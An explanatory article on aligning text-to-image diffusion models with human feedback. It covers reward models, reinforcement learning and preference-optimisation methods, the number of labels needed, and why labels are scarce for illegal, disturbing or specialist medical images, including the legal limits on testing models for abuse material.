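# Can human feedback make image models safe in sensitive and specialised domains where labels are scarce?

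## How are image models trained on human feedback, and how many labels does it usually take?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL-E or FLUX, is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train the model on very large collections of captioned images to produce new images that resemble the collection. This first training gives the model no information about which pictures people like or which ones it should never make. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual results: objects in the wrong number or colour, blurry pictures, and explicit or violent imagery, sometimes when the user did not ask for it.

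The common remedy is to have people judge the model's images, then train it further to produce images they rate highly. Each judgement, of a single image or a pair, is a label. Labels for everyday pictures are easy to get, and the standard methods use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For some kinds of picture, nobody can collect that many, because the images are harmful or illegal to look at, or because only a few specialists can tell a good one from a bad one.

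An image model is safe in the familiar sense if it does not produce harmful images, such as gore, hate symbols or sexual pictures of real people. In specialist work, safety also means accuracy, because a synthetic chest X-ray with the wrong anatomy may mislead a student or doctor who relies on it. Both can be measured as a failure rate, the share of generated images that are harmful or, in a specialist domain, wrong.

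### From noise to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. To train one, engineers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ grows, so early steps leave the image almost intact and the last one leaves only noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. It then has the network estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this a few dozen times. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end.

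The prompt enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image so that similar items lie close together. The best-known source of embeddings is CLIP, a pair of networks released by OpenAI in 2021, one of which embeds text and the other images. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures, so each picture's embedding lies close to that of its caption. Multiplying an image's embedding by a prompt's, entry by entry, and adding the products therefore gives a rough score for how well the image fits the prompt.

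Most systems also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Exaggerating it more makes the pictures follow the prompt more closely, but usually makes them less varied.

Newer generators use flow matching, which *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the dominant approach. The noisy image is a straight-line mixture of the original image $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, and the network predicts the direction from image to noise. The training methods below apply to both kinds of generator, with one adjustment for flow matching.

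The base model is the pretrained generator before any feedback. Fine-tuning trains it further by changing its weights, and changing all of them takes a lot of computation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned FLUX.2 dev, a base model with 32 billion weights, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction. For a weight matrix $W$, the correction is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with width 16 hold 128,000 in total, less than one percent as many.

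### Collecting preference pairs

Most projects ask people to compare images instead of grading them. The result is a preference pair, which is two images for the same prompt with one marked as better. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected these pairs from volunteers through a web application. The user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again.

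In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues paid trained annotators to rate each image for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank the four to nine images for each prompt. Ranking is efficient because $k$ ranked images yield up to $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, or 36 for nine images. Even so, annotating 8,878 prompts took two months.

A single verdict per pair of images doesn't show the criteria on which the preferred image is worse. An image can match the prompt better, for example, but blend an edited region in less smoothly. For *OneReward*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance therefore had annotators choose the best and worst of four images separately for each criterion.

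### From pairs to a score

A reward model is a network that predicts the human judgement of an image. It takes an image $x$ and a prompt $c$ and returns one number, $r(x,c)$. What connects this number to the pairs is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If $x^w$ is the winner and $x^l$ the loser, then

$$P(x^w \text{ beats } x^l) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

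Two images with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c))$.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a preference depends only on each image's own quality, not on how the two images interact. That assumption lets a model trained on pairs score a single image. But adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the score at which an image becomes acceptable. This matters little for taste, but it matters for safety because an image can be better than another and still be harmful.

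PickScore, the CLIP-based model that Kirstain's group trained on Pick-a-Pic, matched users' choices 70.5% of the time on a measure where random guessing gets 56.8%. Human experts got 68.0%, but they were judging other people's prompts without knowing what those people had in mind. The ImageReward model reached 65.1%, and two of its annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time. Much of the remaining error is disagreement among people. To account for this, the model in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) outputs a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single value, so that pairs people disagree on affect it less.

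### Raising the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate many images and keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged, but every picture takes many attempts. Changing the generator is harder because the obvious approach, taken from language models, requires the probability that the model assigns to a finished output, and nobody can compute that exactly for a diffusion model.

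Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got around the difficulty by treating denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step the situation consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The decision is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward arrives only at the end, when there is a picture to score. The probability of the whole picture remains out of reach, but each single step is a draw from an ordinary bell curve whose centre the network supplies, so its probability is easy to calculate. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), changes the weights $\theta$ along this gradient:

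$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0,c)\right]$$

Each term inside the sum is the change in the weights that would make the step just taken more probable. DDPO multiplies each term by the reward of the finished image, adds up the steps and averages over many images. Steps that led to high-scoring images become more likely relative to steps that led to low-scoring ones. Every step of an image gets the same credit regardless of how much it mattered, so the estimate is noisy and the method needs many images. To make several updates from one batch, DDPO also weights each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to keep each update from going too far.

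The reward can come from anything that returns a number. In one of their experiments, it came from a linear model that predicted aesthetic quality from CLIP embeddings and had been trained on 176,000 human ratings.

A generator under this kind of pressure can drift into images that score well and look bad, a failure known as reward hacking. The standard defence is a penalty for leaving the base model behind. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, maximise

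$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\big] \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The two constants set the balance between reward and fidelity to the base model. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images, but nobody can compute that either. Fan and colleagues prove that the sum over steps is never smaller than this divergence, so keeping the sum low also keeps the divergence low.

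A large penalty weight $\beta$ preserves the base model's skill, but also any tendency it has to produce harmful or mistaken images.

Since mid-2025 much of the work has moved to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from language models whose spread to images, video, speech and 3D *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) surveys. GRPO scores each image against others made from the same prompt. The model generates a group of $G$ images, the reward model gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and image $i$ receives

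$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group of four images scores 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so their normalised scores are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training makes the fourth image more likely and the first two less likely. Scoring images relative to their group removes differences between easy and hard prompts, and it avoids the second network that older algorithms needed to estimate the average score. But if every image in a group is harmful, training will still reinforce the highest-scoring one.

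GRPO needs varied attempts, but flow-matching models normally produce one fixed image from a given starting noise. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step without changing the overall distribution of images. During training they also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10, which reduced the compute per attempt without hurting the final pictures. Their method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions. The reward came from an automatic object detector, so this result used no human labels. When they trained on PickScore instead and dropped the KL penalty, image quality held up but the variety of the pictures collapsed.

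These algorithms need so many scores that a reward model has to provide them instead of people. Ban and colleagues generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step, which makes 1,152 images to score. A run of 150 steps needs 172,800 scores.

### Training on the pairs directly

Diffusion-DPO (direct preference optimization for diffusion models) trains the generator directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no reward model. It generates no new images during training. It uses two copies of the generator, updating one and keeping the other frozen as a reference.

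For each pair, the program adds the same noise to both images and asks both copies to predict it. In the notation of Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, the quantity for the winner is

$$L^w = \tfrac12\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,c,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2 - \tfrac12\big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t,c,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

and $L^l$ is the same thing for the loser. A negative value means that the copy in training denoises that image better than the frozen copy does. The loss is

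$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(L^w - L^l)\big)$$

averaged over pairs, steps and noise. It is small when the trained copy has improved more on the winner than on the loser. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to the gap. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with improvement in denoising in the place of the reward. The original DPO, for language models, used the ratio of the probabilities that the two copies give to an output. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains the substitution: that ratio is intractable for diffusion models, while the bound that such models optimise in their ordinary training breaks down into denoising errors, so the errors can approximate it.

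The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so it can fall while the model gets worse at both images, as long as it gets worse at the loser faster. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap widened as intended, but both errors rose and the pictures deteriorated. Their fix shrinks the loser's part of the update whenever that part would raise the winner's error.

### Measuring a whole set of images

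Papers in this field often report FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely generated images match real ones as a set. An older image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into an embedding. The real set and the generated set each get a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how the entries of the embedding vary together, and

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\big)$$

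A lower FID is better, but FID ignores the prompts, and its rankings can differ sharply from people's. Kirstain and colleagues compared nine models on captions of everyday photographs and found a correlation of −0.900 between the FID ranking and the human one, compared with +0.917 for PickScore. Xu and colleagues, with six models, found almost no correlation between the FID and human rankings (0.09). FID is also a poor measure of safety, because a handful of harmful or medically wrong pictures among thousands barely changes an average.

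### The size of the datasets

Three datasets from 2023 underlie much of this work. ImageReward has 136,892 comparisons, and HPDv2, the dataset used to train the reward model HPSv2, has about 798,000. Pick-a-Pic started with 583,747 training examples. According to *FestDPO* (2026), its second version has 851,293 pairs across 58,960 prompts after ties are removed. Diffusion-DPO used these pairs for training.

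Datasets have since grown. HPDv3, from Ma and colleagues, contains 1.17 million comparisons. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in most of these comparisons, so the number of individual labels is several times higher. Ban and colleagues work at Arena, a company whose public website lets visitors vote between the outputs of competing models. They trained their reward model on about five million votes from April 2025 to June 2026, covering more than 100 generators.

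| Dataset | Year | Human comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | 136,892 | trained annotators |
| HPDv2 | 2023 | about 798,000 | annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 2023 | 851,293 without ties | users of a web application |
| HPDv3 | 2025 | 1.17 million | screened annotators, plus choices by Midjourney users |
| HPDv3++ | 2026 | about 212,000, added to HPDv3 | annotators, with an automatic filter |
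| Arena votes | 2026 | about 5 million | visitors to a public website |

The table includes HPDv3++ because labels go out of date. *HPSv3++* (2026) found that a reward model trained on pictures from older generators misranks pictures from newer ones, scoring some poor images too high and good ones too low. To fix this, annotators judged about 309,000 pairs of images from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image. An automatic check then removed nearly a third of the pairs because two AI judges both disagreed with the human. A project may therefore have to collect expensive labels again when the generator changes.

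Xu and colleagues tested whether fewer labels would be enough by retraining their reward model on subsets of the data. BLIP, the image-and-text network they started from, predicted people's choices 57.8% of the time before it had seen any preferences. Accuracy rose to 63.1% with 1,000 prompts (about 15,000 comparisons) and 65.1% with 8,000 prompts, so most of the gain came from the first eighth of the data.

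Ban and colleagues measured the effect on the generator itself. They took versions of their reward model from different points in its training, fine-tuned FLUX.2 dev against each, and had an AI judge compare the results with the base model:

| Preference pairs seen by the reward model | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 53.7% |
| about 100,000 | 60.7% |
| about 500,000 | 61.1% |
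| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

A rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so 10,000 pairs produced about a quarter of the full gain and 100,000 about three quarters. These results come from snapshots of one training run with a single random seed, and a reward model built for 10,000 pairs from the start might do better. The recipe also rewarded images for passing checklists that AI models wrote and marked. With only the preference reward, which was trained on millions of votes, the fine-tuned model won 50.7% of comparisons under one AI judge and 41.7% under another. With the complete recipe, the model gained 69 points from human votes on Arena's live leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct contests with the base model.

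Some recent methods use far fewer labels but draw on other sources of information. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) fine-tuned the generator SDXL on about 30,000 pairs, 3% of Pick-a-Pic v2. It also added four automatic scores to every pair, two of them from HPSv2 and PickScore, which had been trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without human preferences by teaching it to score an image's web caption above a corrupted copy of the same caption. They used labelled data only to choose which layer of the network to read. This training works for judging whether text matches an image, but it doesn't directly teach the model whether the image is harmful or whether a radiologist would accept it.

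Some methods collect feedback from a person during training and do without a large reward dataset. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports results from about 500 labels, whereas an earlier method, D3PO, needed 5,000 to 10,000.

The big datasets also contain little feedback on harmful images. Pick-a-Pic's organisers blocked prompts that contained phrases from a list of explicit terms, banned users who generated explicit content, and filtered the remaining data again before release. As a result, the hundreds of thousands of choices in the dataset are mostly about which of two ordinary pictures looks better.

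## Why are labels scarce in sensitive and specialised domains?

Pick-a-Pic left out explicit pictures by choice, and a company with enough money could probably collect a large dataset of judgements about gore or hate symbols. But money doesn't solve the problem for every kind of picture. Labels are also scarce because of legal bans, harm to annotators and a shortage of specialists. Less obviously, people disagree about what is unsafe, and as a model improves, fewer of its images show a fault. A method that needs 500 labels instead of 500,000 helps a great deal when a specialist's time is short, but where the law forbids the image itself, even one label can't be collected legally.

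### What the law forbids

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the extreme case. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that searches for such images online and has them removed, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Developers have strong reasons to check whether their models can produce this material, but in most countries they are not allowed to.

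In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) set out who may do what with CSAM, mainly from a US perspective. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children.

| | Access it | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | no | no | no |
| AI developers | only in limited cases | only in limited cases | no |
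| Reporting hotlines | yes | yes | no |
| Law enforcement | yes | yes | yes |

Training on human feedback requires a team that can generate images, look at them and update the model. Only law enforcement can lawfully do all three, but Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the budget or technical skill. Hotline staff know the material well but are not allowed to prompt a model to generate more of it. Replacing the human judge with another AI doesn't help, because generating the image is already an offence.

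Developers therefore test something else or don't test at all. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports Thorn's suggestion to assume that a model which can draw a child and can draw a nude adult can also combine the two. Developers can check for each ability separately. This gives them a reason to worry about a model, but it doesn't give them a failure rate or show whether further training has lowered it. Some researchers hope to audit models without generating any images.

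*New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM as speech in the US, but not, for example, faked pornography of teenage girls. Planning a labelling project around that distinction would be legally risky for a company. As of September 2025, Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether models can produce CSAM. Arkansas law has an exception for testing, but it is no defence against federal charges. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. The Department of Justice could also promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, though a later administration could withdraw the promise.

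Lawful cooperation is also slow. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review CSAM. Such delays would severely slow methods that collect labels during training, because these methods need a new judgement after every batch.

The UK has started to change its rules. Creating, possessing or distributing CSAM is a crime there whether or not AI made it, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office conceded that companies were "legally blocked" from testing what their models could produce, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. It was referring to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM, so the legal obstacle extends to some pictures of adults.

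Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) give ministers the power to create a defence for testers whom they authorise. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the defence itself exists only once ministers make regulations, and Parliament must approve those in draft. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government will authorise only a small number of organisations. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a UK government body.)

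The Act defines testing as finding out whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used that way. This would let an authorised tester measure a model's failure rate before and after a round of training, which nobody outside law enforcement can do now. It is much less clear whether a tester could keep the resulting images as preference pairs and train on them. The definition includes activities "in connection with" testing, so much depends on the regulations.

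The Act also creates an offence of making or adapting a program to create such images, punishable by up to five years in prison, though this provision was not yet in force in August 2026. The government says the provision is aimed at offenders and won't criminalise AI developers. It could still matter to safety researchers because, as Kale and colleagues point out, methods for making a model resist harmful fine-tuning often involve training on the task they are meant to block.

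In the European Union, Directive 2011/93/EU shapes national criminal law on CSAM. The most detailed analysis for AI developers concerns Germany, where generating, possessing and distributing CSAM are all crimes. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two public prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed hypothetical cases in which someone uses a published model to make CSAM. They conclude that the user is normally the main offender. The developer, researcher or company head behind the model may also be liable for assisting if they acted with intent, and the quality of the model's content moderation can affect that assessment. A developer who prompted a model for these images in order to label them would be in the same legal position as the user, unless an exemption applied.

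### Harm to the people who label

Most gore, hateful imagery and adult nudity is legal to generate and label in many countries, but people have to look at it to label it. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM and the strain of trying to make a model misbehave can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. They list this as one reason why safety techniques that need a lot of human involvement are hard to apply. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government promised that a group of experts would help design safeguards for the wellbeing of authorised testers.

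Employers can limit the damage by capping the hours each person spends on such images, but this also limits the number of labels. They can also blur the images. Das, Dang and Lease (2020, cited by Kale and colleagues) found that interactive blurring helped content moderators reduce their exposure. Blurring suits a question like "is there blood in this picture?" better than a preference pair, because the annotator may have to study two disturbing images closely to decide which is worse.

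The harm to annotators comes from viewing the images, so collecting fewer labels directly reduces it. AI feedback also helps if the judging model is good enough, because nobody then has to view images that are legal but disturbing.

### Expertise, cost and privacy

Medical images are usually harmless to look at, but very few people can judge them. Any user of a web application can say which of two owls looks nicer, while checking whether a generated bone marrow cell has the right nucleus for its type takes specialists, who have limited time for labelling because they also treat patients.

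If a specialist needs 30 seconds for each comparison, labelling a dataset the size of ImageReward would take about 1,140 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work. Five hundred comparisons would take just over four hours, which a busy department might agree to. Methods that work with few labels have the most to offer in this domain.

When experts can review only a few images, one option is to ask them more about each one. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested whether this extra detail is worth collecting. They used about 5,000 generated images, each rated for satisfaction by nine people. One reward model learned from the satisfaction ratings alone. Others first learned to predict up to twelve separate attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or whether it matched the verbs in the prompt, and then combined these predictions into an overall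 score.

The plain model predicted people's judgements better and needed fewer answers per image. With 1,300 answers, researchers could collect overall ratings for 1,300 images, or an overall rating and all twelve attributes for only 100. But an AI model supplied the attribute scores in this experiment, so careful human answers might have worked better. Detailed feedback did help in a second, artificial experiment, where the researchers knew which attributes determined the preference. A pathologist who can name the features that make a cell wrong is arguably closer to that second case, but this would need testing.

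Privacy rules restrict the real images more than the labels. European data protection law gives health data special protection, and US law limits how hospitals share identifiable records. A generated image of a cell belongs to no patient, so in principle a hospital can send it to outside experts more freely than a real one. But the generator must first learn from real images, and there are few of these for a rare disease. Diffusion models can also reproduce individual training images, so a hospital can't assume that every generated scan is anonymous.

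### People draw the line in different places

More labels reduce random error, but they can't remove a real difference of opinion. Suppose 60% of people think a model should refuse to draw a certain violent scene. With 100 labels, an estimate of that share is typically off by about five percentage points, and with 10,000 labels by about half a point. The extra labels measure the split more precisely, but someone still has to decide what the model should do.

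Training a reward model on everyone's choices together hides their disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 60% of people prefer the milder of two images, that image scores only 0.4 points higher. This reward pushes a generator only weakly towards the milder image, and the minority's view is reflected only in the smaller gap between the scores.

The purpose of an image also matters. In the data that Collins and colleagues used, raters judged each image for a particular use, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide, and the researchers then averaged these scores. Such averaging can be a serious mistake for safety. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) contrast a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy that an ordinary filter might flag as explicit with a parent who wants a much stricter filter.

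The researchers address this by giving the generator a description of the user. To train it, they built Sage, a dataset of 44,100 preference pairs from 1,000 simulated user profiles. They drew attributes such as age, gender, religion and state of health, and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, infer what such a person would want to avoid. They did this for seven kinds of content on which they expect people to differ, including violence, sexuality and self-harm. They treated three other kinds, including illegal content, as off limits for everybody.

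For each concept, such as a particular kind of violence, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe rewrite of it, and an image generator produced a picture from each. Which picture counts as the winner depends on the profile $u$:

$$\text{winner for the unsafe prompt} = \begin{cases} \text{safe image} & \text{if } u \text{ bans the concept} \\ \text{unsafe image} & \text{if } u \text{ allows it} \end{cases}$$

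For the safe prompt, the safe image is always the preferred one. The same two images can therefore appear in the dataset with opposite labels, which would be noise to an ordinary reward model.

The generator receives the profile as an embedding. In this type of diffusion model, cross-attention layers connect the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. Lei and colleagues freeze these layers and add a second branch that connects the profile to the picture in the same way, so the output is the sum $A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{user}}$. They train only the new branch, using the Diffusion-DPO loss with the profile as an extra input. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the branch has 21.9 million weights, about 2.5% of the model. With restrictive profiles, the system suppressed harmful content better than methods that apply one standard to everyone. With permissive profiles, it suppressed less of this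 content and produced better pictures.

This is good evidence that one generator can follow many different boundaries, but little evidence of where real people put them. Lei and colleagues checked their labels with human annotators and report an agreement of κ = 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a language model's guess about what a religious 60-year-old finds offensive can look plausible to annotators and still be a stereotype. Replacing the simulated users with real ones would bring back the shortage of labels, since each group with different limits needs enough labels of its own.

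### Faults become rare as the model improves

A label that says "this image is fine" tells a developer little about what goes wrong. If a share $p$ of the images is bad, then finding one bad image takes $1/p$ labels on average, and finding $k$ of them takes about

$$n \approx \frac{k}{p}$$

The table shows what this means for a project that wants ten bad images, and for one that can afford 500 labels.

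| Failure rate | Labels needed to find ten bad images | Bad images expected in 500 labels | Chance that 500 labels contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9% | about 84 | about 60 | practically zero |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

A specialist who spends 30 seconds on each image would need 83 hours to label 10,000. As a model improves, finding each bad image takes more labels because bad images become rarer. Suppose a model starts with a failure rate of 10%, and each round of training uses ten bad images and halves the rate. The first round would take 100 labels, the second 200, and the seventh 6,400, which is more than the first six combined.

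Comparing images doesn't avoid the problem. A pair reveals a fault only if exactly one image is bad, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, or about one pair in 50 at a failure rate of 1%. GRPO has the same weakness if the judge only marks images as acceptable or unacceptable. At the same failure rate, about 79% of groups of 24 images contain no bad image. All the scores in such a group are equal, so the model learns nothing from it.

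Developers can find bad images with fewer labels by choosing prompts likely to produce them, or by having an automatic classifier pick out suspicious images for a person to check. Either method can raise the share of bad images among those labelled from 1% to, say, 50%, so that finding ten takes about 20 labels. This saves time, but the annotator still has to look at ten bad images. The labels also no longer measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the developer selected images that were likely to be bad. And a classifier mostly picks out the kinds of fault its makers already knew about, so an unfamiliar one, such as a subtle error in a rare type of cell, may never reach the person who could recognise it.

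## Can a few hundred human judgements retrain an image model?

Many labels in a fixed dataset describe faults that the model being trained doesn't have, either because a different model generated the images or because training has already fixed those faults. With online feedback, people judge images that the model has just produced, so every label applies to the current model. D3PO and HERO both use online feedback, and on one task HERO matched D3PO with less than a quarter of the labels.

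### D3PO: training directly on live labels

In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) wanted to correct faults such as deformed hands, but no existing model could reliably score images for these faults. Training such a reward model would have required a large collection of images of normal and deformed hands, so they adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need one.

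The obstacle was memory. DPO for language models treats the whole output as one decision. An image takes 20 to 50 denoising steps, and updating the weights for all of them at once means storing about 6 GB of intermediate results per step, more than 100 GB in total. D3PO instead treats every step as its own decision, as DDPO does, and updates the weights one step at a time. For a preferred image $w$ and a rejected image $l$, the loss at one step is

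$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

The steps are draws from bell curves, as in DDPO. With centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma_t$, this gives

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

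This value is positive when the copy in training predicts the step more closely than the frozen copy does. Training therefore makes the steps that produced the preferred image more likely relative to those that produced the rejected one. D3PO needs the intermediate noisy images as well as the finished picture, so it can't learn from a collection that has only finished pictures, such as Pick-a-Pic.

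People can't judge half-finished images that are still noisy, so Yang and colleagues assume that if one finished image is better than another, each step in making it was also better than the matching step for the other. One judgement then yields 20 training examples, though some are probably wrong.

In the hand and safety tasks, the labeller looks at seven images that started from the same noise and ticks the deformed or unsafe ones. D3PO treats every unticked image as better than every ticked one, and doesn't rank images within either group. If the labeller ticks three of the seven, this gives 12 possible preference pairs. After each round, the newly trained model becomes the frozen reference for the next, so the model can drift further from the base model than it could with a single fixed reference.

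| D3PO task | Labels per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hands | 1,000 images | 5 | 5,000 |
| Safer images | 1,000 images | 10 | 10,000 |
| Better match with the prompt | 4,000 pairs | 10 | 40,000 |

The hand task used a single prompt, "1 hand", and the safety task used 14. The last task drew on 10,000 varied prompts and the work of 16 people. On 300 test prompts, raters chose D3PO's picture as the best match 55.7% of the time, against 14.7% for the base model, with the remaining votes split between two other fine-tuning methods. But this last task took eight times as many labels as the hand task. The usual figure of 5,000 to 10,000 labels for D3PO applies to narrow tasks.

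### HERO's loop

Hiranaka and colleagues designed HERO to get more out of each label. It turns a person's yes or no into a graded score and starts each new batch of images from noise that has already led to good ones. They presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

A round begins with 64 images generated from one prompt, or 128 in the hand experiment. A person marks each image as good or bad and then picks the best one. Marking takes about half a second per image. Picking the best takes three to five seconds, or about ten with 128 images.

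A small network then learns an embedding from these marks. It works on Stable Diffusion's compressed version of each image and has only three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, so it trains quickly. The aim is to place good images close to the best one and bad images further away. Let $S$ be the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For every combination of the best image $b$, a good image $g$ and a bad image $d$, training reduces the triplet loss

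$$\max\{\,S(b,d)-S(b,g)+0.5,\;0\,\}$$

The loss is zero once the good image is at least 0.5 more similar to the best image than the bad one is. If the similarities are 0.6 for the good image and 0.4 for the bad one, the loss is 0.3 and training widens the gap. The formula in the paper has the two similarities the other way round. If $S$ is a similarity, as the paper says, that would drive good images away from the best one. During this training, a few extra layers process the embeddings before the comparison, and HERO drops those layers when it computes rewards.

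Combining the marks in threes is one reason why a small number of them can be useful. If 26 of 64 images are good, the best one can be grouped with any of the 25 other good images and any of the 38 bad ones, which makes 950 triplets. These overlap heavily, so they carry much less information than 950 separate judgements, but a small network can still train on them.

The reward of an image $x_0$ is its similarity to the best image in the learned embedding $E$:

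$$r(x_0)=\frac{E(x_0)\cdot E(x_0^{\text{best}})}{\|E(x_0)\|\,\|E(x_0^{\text{best}})\|}$$

HERO passes this reward to DDPO, which updates the generator through LoRA. HERO trains on only the last few denoising steps of each image. In the hand experiment, this cut the training time per round from about ten minutes to two and a half, so the person labelling the images waits less between batches.

The next batch doesn't start from fresh random noise. HERO has stored the starting noise of every approved image, and it draws new starting noise from the neighbourhood of those:

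$$x_T\sim\rho\,\mathcal N(x_T^{\text{best}},\varepsilon^2 I)+\frac{1-\rho}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathcal N(x_T^{g},\varepsilon^2 I)$$

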